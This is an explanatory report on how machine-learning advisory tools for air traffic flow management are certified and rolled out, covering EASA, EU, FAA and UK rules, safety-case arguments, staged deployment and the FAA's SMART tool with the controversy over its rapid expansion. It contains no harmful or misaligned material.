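| 14:04 | The manager puts a temporary hold on the 12 flights and phones B's supervisor |
| 14:06 | The supervisor says B will take only 30 flights an hour from 15:30 |
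| 14:07 | The manager rejects the suggestion and chooses "capacity out of date" as the reason |
| 14:08 | With B's limit corrected, the raw counts show room for four flights in B and four in C |
| 14:09 | The supervisors of B and C agree to take them |
| 14:10 | The manager sends new routes to eight flights and keeps the other four on the ground |

Accepting the suggestion would have put 38 flights into a sector that could take 30. The adviser's conditions would not have prevented this, because a supervisor had confirmed B's capacity within the past hour and the new figure was still above 70% of the usual one. The neighbouring centre's flow manager might also have agreed to the reroute, since their screen showed the same capacity of 40, so the phone call was the only independent check.

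The hold at 14:04 matters as much as the call. If B's supervisor had not answered and the suggestion had lapsed, all 42 flights would still have been heading for A. With the hold, an unanswered call causes some delay but the sectors stay safe. The hold causes no delay if the manager decides by 14:10.

The sequence takes eight minutes and leaves none to spare. If a second suggestion with the same deadline had appeared at 14:03, the manager could not have checked both. The sensible response would be to hold the second group of flights too and come back to them later. An exercise should include this situation, because the manager could accept both suggestions with two clicks, without checking them.

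## Meeting the rules for approval

A centre that wants to use the reroute adviser has to get approval from a regulator as well as its own managers. Aviation authorities have approved software for decades, but their usual method starts from written requirements, and no one writes requirements for most of what a learned model does. Europe, the United States and the United Kingdom are all adapting their rules, but as of December 2026 none has finished rules for learned models in air traffic.

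### Why tracing code to requirements fails

In conventional assurance, engineers write a requirement such as "warn the flow manager when planned entries exceed a sector's capacity". A programmer writes code for it, and a tester checks that, with a capacity of 40, the warning appears at 41 flights and not at 40. An auditor can then pick any line of code and ask which requirement it serves. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests run, partly to find code that serves no requirement.

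The code of a learned model is short and ordinary, but the model's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and no requirement explains why one of them is 0.37 instead of 0.41. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies writing an industry standard, identifies the main gap in current certification as the inability to trace the detailed design directly to what the system is supposed to do.

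Structural coverage also stops being useful. In many neural networks, a single test input runs every line of code, so coverage reaches 100% without showing how the network will handle the next input. Tests can cover the branches of a decision tree, but the condition at each branch comes from the training data.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. The evidence for approval must therefore come more from the data and the tests. This makes rare disruptions harder to assess, because a reviewer may notice a requirement missing from a document but can easily overlook a type of disruption missing from three years of traffic records.

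### EASA's levels and learning assurance

The most detailed guidance comes from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, which published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA assigns each system a level based on how much the system does and how much authority the user keeps. The examples below apply these levels to flow management.

| Level | What the software does | Possible example |
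|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | A forecast of sector entries |
| 1B | Supports a choice between options | The reroute adviser |
| 2A | Decides or acts, while the user can check and override everything | A reroute that takes effect unless the manager objects |
| 2B | Shares tasks with the user and reallocates them as conditions change | Software that takes over some sectors when the manager is busy |
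| 3A and 3B | Decides and acts with a person stepping in only after an alert, or with nobody involved | Automatic rerouting overnight |

Air traffic software also has a separate software assurance level, from 1 (the strictest) to 4, based on how much harm a failure could do. At first, EASA will accept supervised models, which train on examples with known outcomes, only at levels 3 and 4. If the hazard analysis puts the reroute adviser at level 2, good test results will not get it approved. The team would have to narrow the task until the worst error does less harm, for example by limiting how many flights the adviser can send to one sector in an hour.

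Learning assurance is EASA's replacement for the part of conventional assurance that no longer works. It means planned, documented work to show that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen. The main steps are:

1. Write the requirements and define the operational design domain.
2. Collect and prepare the data, and check that they are correct and represent the whole domain.
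3. Choose the type of model and the training method, then train it.
4. Test the trained model on separate data, including abnormal inputs.
5. Build the version that will run in service, and check that it behaves like the one that was trained.
6. Check independently that the data and the training met the requirements.

For rare disruptions, most of the difficulty is in the second step. If the domain includes ash closures, the team needs data that represent them, and traffic records contain almost none. The team can construct some, as earlier sections described, or exclude ash closures from the domain. If it excludes them, EASA still expects it to analyse what happens when the model receives inputs from outside its domain, and to limit the effects. The domain can also include linked ranges, so that the permitted value of one condition depends on another. This partly solves the problem of combinations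 that the records don't contain.

The guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval, not models that keep learning in service. Each retrained version of the adviser would therefore have to go through the process for changes.

### Europe's proposed rules and the AI Act

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now turning it into rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final specifications for 2027, along with general guidance on how to comply.

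The plan leaves changes to air traffic rules to a later proposal, scheduled for consultation in 2026. That proposal seems to be late, since EASA (2026) did not mention it when summarising its AI work for a conference of aviation authorities that September. The summary lists a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA released in June with comments due by 12 August. This issue adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, so developers of learned conflict resolution now have a draft to work from.

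The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, affects air traffic indirectly. Its list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic. However, Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI used as a safety component. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, records, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to these requirements.

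In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission took comments until 23 June on how to decide which systems are high-risk. EASA's timetable matters more than these dates for a flow management tool, because the duties will apply to it through aviation rules.

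A centre can need approval even before these rules apply. Under Regulation 2017/373, an air traffic services provider that changes its "functional system", which includes people and procedures as well as equipment, must notify its authority and justify the change. EASA notes that these providers must assess safety, whereas other providers only have to show that their service will behave as specified. The same advisory model could therefore need a full safety assessment at a control centre but a narrower assessment at a separate flow management unit, although bad advice would overload the same controllers in either case.

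### The joint industry standard

Regulators often accept an industry standard as one way to comply with their rules. For learned models, that standard will be a single text, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It comes from a joint committee that the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed in 2019. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the text as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

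The first issue of the standard will cover only frozen, supervised models. SAE International and EUROCAE set its upper limit at software assurance level 2, one level stricter than EASA will initially accept. A team could therefore follow the standard and still have its level 2 system refused in Europe.

The draft also leaves out information security and human factors. Two of the larger risks described earlier, falsified data and managers who accept bad advice, fall under these subjects. The committee is preparing separate reports on both, also due at the end of December, but until then compliance with the standard would give little assurance about either risk.

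### The United States

The FAA has a plan for learned models but no detailed rules. Its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance, published in 2024, distinguishes learned AI, which developers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA can assess a frozen model once and then again at each update, but a model that keeps changing may soon differ from the version the FAA assessed. The roadmap places no duties on developers of flow management tools, but it recommends starting with lower-risk uses and relying on existing aviation rules and industry standards where possible.

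Changes to American air traffic services go through safety risk management, a process that predates machine learning. A panel of controllers, engineers and other specialists describes the system, identifies hazards, rates each one by severity and likelihood, assesses whether the risk is acceptable, and decides how to reduce it. A change with a high-risk hazard cannot go ahead until the panel has found a way to lower the risk. The FAA both runs the air traffic service and regulates it, through a separate oversight office.

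Nothing in this process is specific to learned models, so its results depend heavily on the conditions the panel considers. The earlier hazard example had 0.1 harmful outcomes on an ordinary day and 16 on a crisis day. If one day in 100 is a crisis, the average is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 16 ≈ 0.26 a day. A panel that used this average would underestimate the crisis rate by a factor of about 60. The process lets the panel analyse a hazard separately for each "system state", or set of conditions the system can be in. A large airspace closure and the loss of a data feed should each be treated as a separate system state.

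A second set of duties comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to govern federal agencies' own use of AI. Under the memorandum, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as safety. Safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, such as traffic control systems, are presumed to be high-impact. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and assess its likely impact. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train the people who use it, and make sure they can intervene. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

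The two processes overlap, but neither replaces the other. Safety risk management is used to assess whether a change to air traffic services is safe, but the quality of the training data can go unexamined if nobody on the panel raises it. The memorandum covers testing and monitoring of the AI but sets no acceptable rate of overloaded sectors.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. Its government asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) adopted these in its 2024 strategy for AI and is working out what they mean for aviation.

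Air traffic providers are bound by an older regulation. The UK kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373 when it left the EU, so a provider such as NATS must still notify the CAA of a change to its functional system and support the change with a documented safety argument. The provider has more freedom to choose its evidence than it would under EASA's list of objectives, but less guidance on how much is enough.

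### What each set of rules asks about abnormal conditions

| Rules | Conditions outside the training data | Degraded inputs | Monitoring | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance (2024) | Analyse inputs outside the domain and limit their effects | Plan for degraded modes | Record data and keep reassessing safety in service | User can override at Levels 1 and 2 |
| AI Act, high-risk requirements | Manage foreseeable risks | Withstand errors, faults and manipulated data | Keep automatic logs | User can reject or stop the output and knows the risk of over-reliance |
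| ARP6983/ED-324 draft | Set requirements for data and performance | Deliberate attacks left out | Model stays frozen in service | Left out |
| FAA safety risk management | Only if the panel treats them as a system state | Only if the panel treats them as a hazard | Track the predicted risks after the change | Only as a way to reduce a hazard |
| M-25-21 | Test for expected real-world results | No specific test | Look for changes in the data and the setting | Trained users who can intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable |
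| UK rules and principles | General duty to justify the change | The same | Check that the change stays as safe as argued | General principle of accountability |

None of these rules specifies how many crises a model must have handled successfully. The EASA guidance comes closest to meeting the needs of a team worried about rare disruptions, because it calls for planning for inputs from outside the domain in every case. Under the American process, a team can satisfy the panel without considering an ash closure if the panel doesn't think of one.

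### Whether advisory tools escape the stricter duties

Calling a tool advisory helps its developers less than they might hope, although less authority usually means lighter duties. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists flow management among the uses of AI that the agency is considering, and the agency's guidance covers advisory tools at Level 1. These tools have fewer objectives to meet on teamwork between people and software, but their assurance level still depends on the harm a failure could do.

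The boundary between levels is also not always clear. Suppose a manager clicks "accept" and the adviser then sends the new routes by itself. EASA allows some automatic action at Level 1 in one passage, but in another it puts automatic action in Level 2A even when the user made the decision. When in doubt, the applicant must assume the higher level, so the accept button could move the adviser from Level 1B to 2A. The level also depends on the most the system can do, so switching off an automatic mode on busy days does not lower it.

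The newer distinction between verified and unverified output may matter more. EASA now suggests that a tool may need no qualification (formal approval of the tool itself) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related task without such a check, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk. A traffic forecasting tool might be exempt if a staff planner compares its forecasts with a separate count. A tool that advises a flow manager would not be exempt if it made too many suggestions to check, or if the only check used the same data feed as the tool.

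Other rules are more flexible. EU law generally requires a certificate for equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft, but only a statement of compliance for flow management equipment. An authority in the EU or the UK can decide not to review a change if its possible consequences are mild and the provider's argument is familiar. In the United States, a panel that finds no hazard can end its assessment there, and an agency can argue in writing that a tool is not high-impact. But under M-25-21, a tool can still be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. If managers accept nearly every suggestion, the advice is plainly a principal basis for what they do.

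### Building a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim about the system, evidence from tests and records, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Without the argument, a regulator may receive 2,000 pages of test results and have no reason to think they cover an airspace closure caused by volcanic ash.

De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, in *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, show one way to build such an argument for safety-critical air traffic software. Their examples use data from three large European airports, and one of them sets the spacing between landing aircraft. A first model predicts a quantity such as the time an aircraft needs to reach the runway. A second adds a buffer, so that the total is too low in no more than an agreed share of cases, such as 2%. The software then uses the models only in groups of cases where this holds.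 For a group *G*, the condition is

$$P\big(f(x) + b(x) < y \mid x \in G\big) < \alpha$$

where *f* is the prediction, *b* the buffer, *y* the true value and α the agreed share. In all other cases, the software switches to a cautious rule that does not depend on the models. The researchers also propose testing the whole system on constructed inputs that include very rare events.

Checking each group separately requires a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 2%, a team needs 149 cases from that group with no errors. No centre has 149 hours of traffic next to a large ash closure, so that group would fail the check and the software would use the cautious rule, as it should. This works only if someone has defined ash closures as a group. If the checks cover only runway and aircraft type, an hour during an ash closure can pass them all.

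The reroute adviser's scope statement already says that the adviser should withdraw when an unplanned closure affects its routes. The team might therefore make this claim: "When ash closes airspace on its routes, the adviser does not cause any sector to receive more flights than it can handle." The argument for this claim has three steps, and the claim fails if any of them fails. The test results are invented, and the last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with them at 95% confidence.

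| Step in the argument | Evidence | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser receives word of the closure before it sends flights the wrong way | Replays of ten past eruptions, with one failure | 39% |
| It withdraws once it has the warning | 299 simulated eruptions, with no failures | 1% |
| Managers safely complete or cancel the reroutes already under way | 30 exercises, with no failures | 9.5% |

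The one failure could be Hayli Gubbi, where the first advisory came late. The chance that at least one step fails is no greater than the sum of the three rates, whether or not the failures are related:

$$P(\text{claim fails}) \le p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 0.39 + 0.01 + 0.095 = 0.495$$

The total of nearly 50% is far too high for approval. Each of the three rates also has a 5% chance of being an underestimate, so the team can have only 85% confidence in the total. A regulator who saw only the 299 successful simulations might have been too confident in the system. Running another 1,000 simulations would barely change the result, because nearly all the doubt comes from the other two steps.

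The team can improve the first step by adding a simple check, written as ordinary code, that blocks any suggestion that would put a sector over its confirmed capacity. A late warning then does harm only if this check also fails. If the check passes 59 tests built around late warnings, its failure rate is at most 5%. The chance that both fail is therefore also at most 5%, which brings the total down to 5 + 1 + 9.5 = 15.5%. Multiplying 39% by 5% would give a lower figure, but it would be wrong because the two failures may share a cause. If nobody knows about the ash, the sector capacities are probably out of date as well. The exercises with managers are now the weakest part, so the team can work on those next.

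Whether 15.5% is acceptable depends on what would happen without the adviser. EASA asks that a system with a learned model carry no more risk than an equivalent traditional one. The exercises should therefore also repeat the same closures with managers using only the existing tools.

The regulator should also ask what evidence would prove the claim wrong. The simulated eruptions in the second step probably use clean data, while a real warning may arrive with the wrong code, as Oman's did. In the third step, managers in an exercise know something is about to happen. The team should list such weaknesses in the safety case, say what it has done about each, and name the events in service that would reopen the case, such as an overload after an accepted reroute or an eruption reported late to the adviser.

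## Bringing a system into service in stages: the FAA's SMART tool

Some weaknesses in a safety case appear only when busy staff use the tool with live traffic. Introducing the tool in stages limits the harm while the team looks for them. Each stage ends at a gate, a set of results the tool must achieve before more people receive its advice. The FAA expanded SMART from one region to the whole United States in 50 days and has published little about how it made that decision.

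### Shadow mode, limited trial and wider use

In shadow mode, the tool runs on live data while nobody acts on its output. This tests forecasts well, because the team can compare each one with the actual count a few hours later. Recommendations are harder to judge, because the team can't observe what would have happened if they had been followed. If the tool proposes moving 12 flights into sector B, the team can still add those 12 to B's actual count. If B had 35 flights that hour and has a capacity of 40, the move would have raised the count to 47, which is 7 over capacity.

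Shadow mode also lets a team test the tool on faulty inputs during real traffic without risk. The team can cut one radar feed to a hidden copy of the tool, or delay the flight plans that copy receives from one centre by half an hour, and see whether it withdraws its advice.

In a limited trial, a few managers start receiving suggestions for a few sectors, and an extra colleague on shift checks them. To measure the benefit, the software can hide its suggestions during randomly chosen hours but still record them. The team then compares delays for flights whose suggestions managers could see with delays for flights whose suggestions were hidden. If delays have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, about 140 flights in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute difference. The trial would need more flights in practice, because flights avoiding the same storm are not independent.

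In the wider-use stage, control centres join a few at a time, preferably in random order. At two a month, all 22 American en route centres would join within 11 months. The rollout would span nearly every season, and centres that have not yet joined would provide a comparison.

| Stage | Who acts on the advice | Service evidence for the next gate | Safety evidence for the next gate |
|---|---|---|---|
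| Shadow mode | Nobody | Forecasts beat simple flight counts on ordinary and disrupted days | The advice would not have overfilled sectors, even when the team cut feeds |
| Limited trial | Managers at one centre | Less delay than in hours with hidden advice | No overloads after accepted reroutes; managers reject wrong advice in exercises and can work without the tool |
| Wider use | Managers at a few more centres each month | A similar benefit at each new centre | No more overloads or losses of separation than at centres still waiting |

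Approval to move to the next stage can't depend on a real crisis occurring during a trial. There have been two nationwide ground stops in about 25 years, and at that rate a 50-day trial has a 1% chance of including one and a 90-day trial has a 2% chance. Evidence about rare disruptions therefore has to come mostly from replays, constructed crises and exercises.

The team should write down the thresholds before each stage starts, and the person who applies them should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. If an overload follows an accepted reroute, the team should return the tool to the previous stage until they understand the cause.

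NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability* describes a tool that is moving through such stages. Airlines and controllers currently negotiate bad-weather reroutes by voice, one flight at a time. NASA, the FAA and three large US airlines built a digital replacement and tested it in operations. NASA is now handing it to the FAA and the airlines, which will evaluate it further and develop procedures for it.

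### How SMART works

In May 2026 three companies were working on the FAA's project. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes a participant who said the project was not focused on "safety critical functions". On 22 June the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a startup that already sold route-planning software to airlines.

The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years. *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software* (Ryan, 2026) explains that it covers two products, though news reports and lawmakers often attach the whole sum to SMART. The larger product, Flow Management Data and Services, will replace the software that the FAA's command centre uses to balance traffic with capacity. SMART is an addition to that system. The Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) says the two together should identify delays days, weeks and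 even months ahead.

SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to forecast where traffic will exceed capacity and to propose other routes or times. The staffing data would have been useful during the controller shortage of November 2025.

According to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), a team at one site near Washington studies SMART's output and sends recommendations to the command centre, which forwards them to local facilities. Ryan reports that local management then decides whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

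Three groups of people can therefore stop a bad recommendation. If each missed 30% of errors independently, 2.7% would get through. But if the second and third groups assume the first has already checked, or look at the same wrong data, close to 30% could get through. Passing a recommendation through three groups also takes time, which matters when a storm is moving.

According to a government fact sheet cited by Ortutay and Funk, the FAA now closes airspace around storms in large rectangular boxes, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could fly through safely. SMART is meant to help managers use those gaps. This could greatly reduce delays, but a gap may close while aircraft are on their way to it, leaving controllers to reroute several flights at once. The FAA should therefore count the flights that have to leave their new route because of weather, as well as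 the minutes saved.

### What the FAA has not explained

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a short summary for the public, says that SMART uses AI to predict traffic flows and runs in the cloud. It mentions no test results and no conditions under which the tool should stop giving advice. The public descriptions also do not say what kind of models SMART uses, which years of traffic its developers trained them on, or how often its forecasts are wrong.

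Knowing what type of model SMART uses would help answer basic questions about how it could fail. If it forecasts demand with decision trees, its forecasts will level off once traffic exceeds the busiest levels on record. If it chooses routes with an optimiser, it may keep traffic within the sector capacities it is given, but those figures could be wrong. Running SMART in the cloud could keep it available when an FAA network fails, although its data might then be late or incomplete.

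Descriptions of SMART's first task also differ. Daleo (2026), in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*, reported that it would start with en route airspace above 24,000 feet. Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, reported that the FAA would first use it to reschedule flights cancelled for bad weather. The results the FAA later published were for reroutes. These uses can coexist, but each needs its own tests because a tool that reschedules cancelled flights well may still send too many aircraft into one sector.

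### From Washington to the whole country

| Date in 2026 | Days since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 0 | SMART starts advising on traffic around Washington's three main airports |
| 9 October | 18 | More than two dozen lawmakers ask the FAA to pause it |
| 13 October | 22 | House Democrats ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for an audit |
| 10 November | 50 | The FAA extends SMART to all 22 en route centres |
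| 13 November | 53 | A network failure leads to a nationwide ground stop |
| 24 November | 64 | House Democrats ask for proof that the FAA validated the system |
| 20 December | 90 | A 90-day evaluation would have ended |

In a letter dated 9 October, the lawmakers wrote that they understood a 90-day evaluation would come before national use (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had some reason to think so, since FAA administrator Bryan Bedford hoped to use SMART more widely after 90 days of testing, according to a Politico report quoted in *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool* (LampLighter, 2026). In mid-October, Shepardson still described the plan as a gradual expansion. Four weeks later, the FAA extended SMART to every en route centre at once.

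The FAA has not publicly explained the change. It may consider the national service part of the same evaluation, and waiting another 40 days would probably have added little evidence about crises. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger loss, since all 22 centres started using SMART on the same day. Comparing traffic before and after 10 November won't help much either, because the ground stop disrupted flights for three days almost immediately afterwards.

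One argument for expanding quickly is that the tool only advises, and an airline industry official told Politico that it would create no new procedures for controllers or airlines. Another is that expansion would produce evidence faster than the Washington trial did. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted reroute in 1,000 leads to an overload, the FAA would need 2,995 accepted reroutes with no overloads. That would take more than two years at the trial's rate of 3.6 a day, but about 38 days if each of the 22 centres produced reroutes at that rate. Expansion would provide this evidence only if someone records overloads, and the FAA has not said whether anyone does.

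### What 180 rerouted flights can show

The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights between its launch and 10 November, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, or about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons in total. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. Neither city is near Washington, so the count seems to include flights outside the announced trial area.

These figures suggest that passing the software's advice through specialists to local managers works on ordinary days, and that managers found some of the advice worth taking. The figures are evidence about service, but the FAA published none on overloaded sectors or losses of separation among the affected flights.

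Even the benefit is uncertain, because the FAA did not report a comparison group. Managers rerouted flights around storms long before SMART existed. If they would have found the same route for half of the 180 flights anyway, the tool's contribution averages 5 minutes a flight. The saving also depends on whether the ten minutes are measured against the flight plan or against a delay that SMART itself predicted.

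An average can also hide flights that lost time. If 150 flights each saved 14 minutes and 30 each lost 10, the average saving would still be 10 minutes. Rerouting could also delay other traffic. If every rerouted flight added one minute of delay to each of ten other flights, the total saving would be zero. The FAA hasn't said how many recommendations managers rejected, or how many accepted recommendations turned out badly.

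The results provide almost no evidence about rare disruptions. They come from seven weeks of one autumn, with no nationwide ground stop or large closure for volcanic ash. They also cover only flights for which a better route was available. In a large airspace closure, the harder task is deciding which flights to hold, which the results don't cover.

The FAA could learn more from records it probably already has. If it stored SMART's timestamped forecasts, analysts could compare them with actual traffic and with the older system's forecasts, both overall and on the worst tenth of days. This would still not measure the effect of SMART's recommendations, but it would show whether its forecasts lose accuracy faster than the older system's as conditions worsen.

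### Airlines and staff

Airlines supported the idea of SMART but later worried about its launch. In June, Chris Sununu, head of the trade group Airlines for America, called it "an encouraging step forward". By September, according to Politico, airlines had spent weeks trying to find out how far the FAA would build SMART into daily traffic management. Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026) reported that days before the launch, they still could not find out whether they could opt out. Their concern eased when the FAA said it would begin with limited use.

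Airlines' ability to opt out matters for testing as well as for their freedom of choice. A dispatcher who receives a new route has to check fuel, crew hours and weather, so airlines are among those who can catch a bad recommendation. They can do this well only if they know a route came from SMART and can refuse it without losing their place in the queue.

Criticism from staff is mostly second-hand. The lawmakers wrote in October that several sources had told them frontline workers learned of the launch days before it happened, or not at all. In November they cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about the speed of the deployment. Neither claim is confirmed. Such late notice would have left some of the people meant to judge the tool's advice no time to practise rejecting it, making automation bias more likely. Retaliation could also mean that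 the FAA hears less about errors.

Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that the agency needs a way to verify SMART's output, and that it will take a while to show that the tool works. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, said that no other country has a working tool like it. If he is right, the FAA can't use evidence of how a similar tool performed during another agency's crises.

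### Lawmakers' questions and the replies

On the day SMART started, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for the FAA to suspend it. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that a conversation with Bedford relieved some of Beyer's worries, but a week later Beyer helped lead the letter of 9 October. In that letter, the lawmakers asked the most useful questions about rare disruptions: how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during system outages.

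| Question | What the FAA, its department or ASI has said publicly |
|---|---|
| How does SMART perform in severe weather? | It has helped to route flights around weather. No test results |
| How does it perform with degraded data? | No answer |
| What happens if SMART fails? | It does not feed information directly into the control system. No published fallback procedure |
| Can staff override it? | Yes, people make the decisions. No details of how they record an override |
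| What would make the 90-day evaluation a success? | No criteria. Results for flights, minutes and fuel |
| Did the FAA complete its safety risk management process? | No published document |
| Is SMART "high-impact" under memorandum M-25-21? | No published decision |

*House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that four days later, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the GAO to examine how the FAA manages safety risks, the measures it uses to judge SMART, and its strategy for developing and deploying the tool. They also worried that the AI might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. That word usually describes language models that invent facts. Nobody has said publicly whether SMART includes a language model, but errors from an ordinary forecasting model can cause similar problems.

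The FAA and its parent department have mainly replied that people stay in charge. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said controllers would always control the airspace. ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said the AI does the calculations and the human operator decides whether to follow them. As far as outsiders can tell, these statements describe the tool's authority accurately, but they don't answer the questions about degraded data, because a person who sees only the wrong forecast has little reason to reject the advice.

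ASI also argues that airlines have already proved its technology. Alaska Airlines, Delta Air Lines, United Airlines and the US Air Force use its Flyways platform, in which the company says it has invested nearly $100 million. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that dispatchers at Alaska were sceptical at first but came to accept the software as a decision aid.

Airline use is evidence that the software runs reliably and that professionals find it helpful. It is weaker evidence that the software can manage a whole country's traffic, a concern sceptics also raised with OPB. An airline that moves ten flights into a quiet sector usually leaves room for others, but if the FAA gives every airline the same advice, the sector fills up. ASI could strengthen its argument by publishing how Flyways performed on bad days. For example, if any of these airlines used it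 during the January 2023 outage, their records would show what it recommended when departures stopped and then restarted.

### SMART and the ground stop of 13 November

The nationwide ground stop came three days after the expansion, and people asked whether SMART had caused it. That evening Duffy said there was "no possible way" it had. According to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026), his reason was that SMART is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers the aircraft near airports and en route. ASI also denied that SMART, any of its other products or its integration with the FAA was responsible.

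Duffy's reason supports a narrower claim than the one he made, because software that only reads data can still overload a network. The later findings about the network are stronger evidence because they point to other equipment. The FAA's conclusion looks sound, though the investigation is not finished.

The same separation limits the harm SMART can do, because a fault in it should not remove aircraft from a controller's screen. The main remaining safety risk is an overloaded sector.

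There seems to be no public account of whether or how the FAA used SMART during the stop or the recovery. Such an account would be useful, because the recovery was a hard test of a kind that trials almost never include. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and at least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05 p.m. Medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement were exempt. Duffy said that charter flights carrying 60 to 100 passengers would go ahead of smaller aircraft when departures resumed. A model trained on past traffic would not have had that rule unless someone entered it.

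The FAA's summary says that SMART speeds up recovery from weather and congestion, so the agency has good reason to examine what happened. It could learn from the logs which data streams stopped, whether SMART marked them as missing, and what SMART forecast for the hours after 8:15 p.m. It could also check whether specialists sent any recommendations that evening and whether local managers accepted them. If the FAA switched SMART off, it would be useful to know when and why. Under the evaluation lawmakers expected, the stop would have fallen on day 53 of 90, when only the Washington area would have been receiving advice.

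On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They asked for the data the FAA had used to validate SMART and asked what would keep air traffic control working if the tool failed. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) gives their deadline as 30 November. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. No reply seems to have become public by 5 December, and SMART's validation data remain unpublished.
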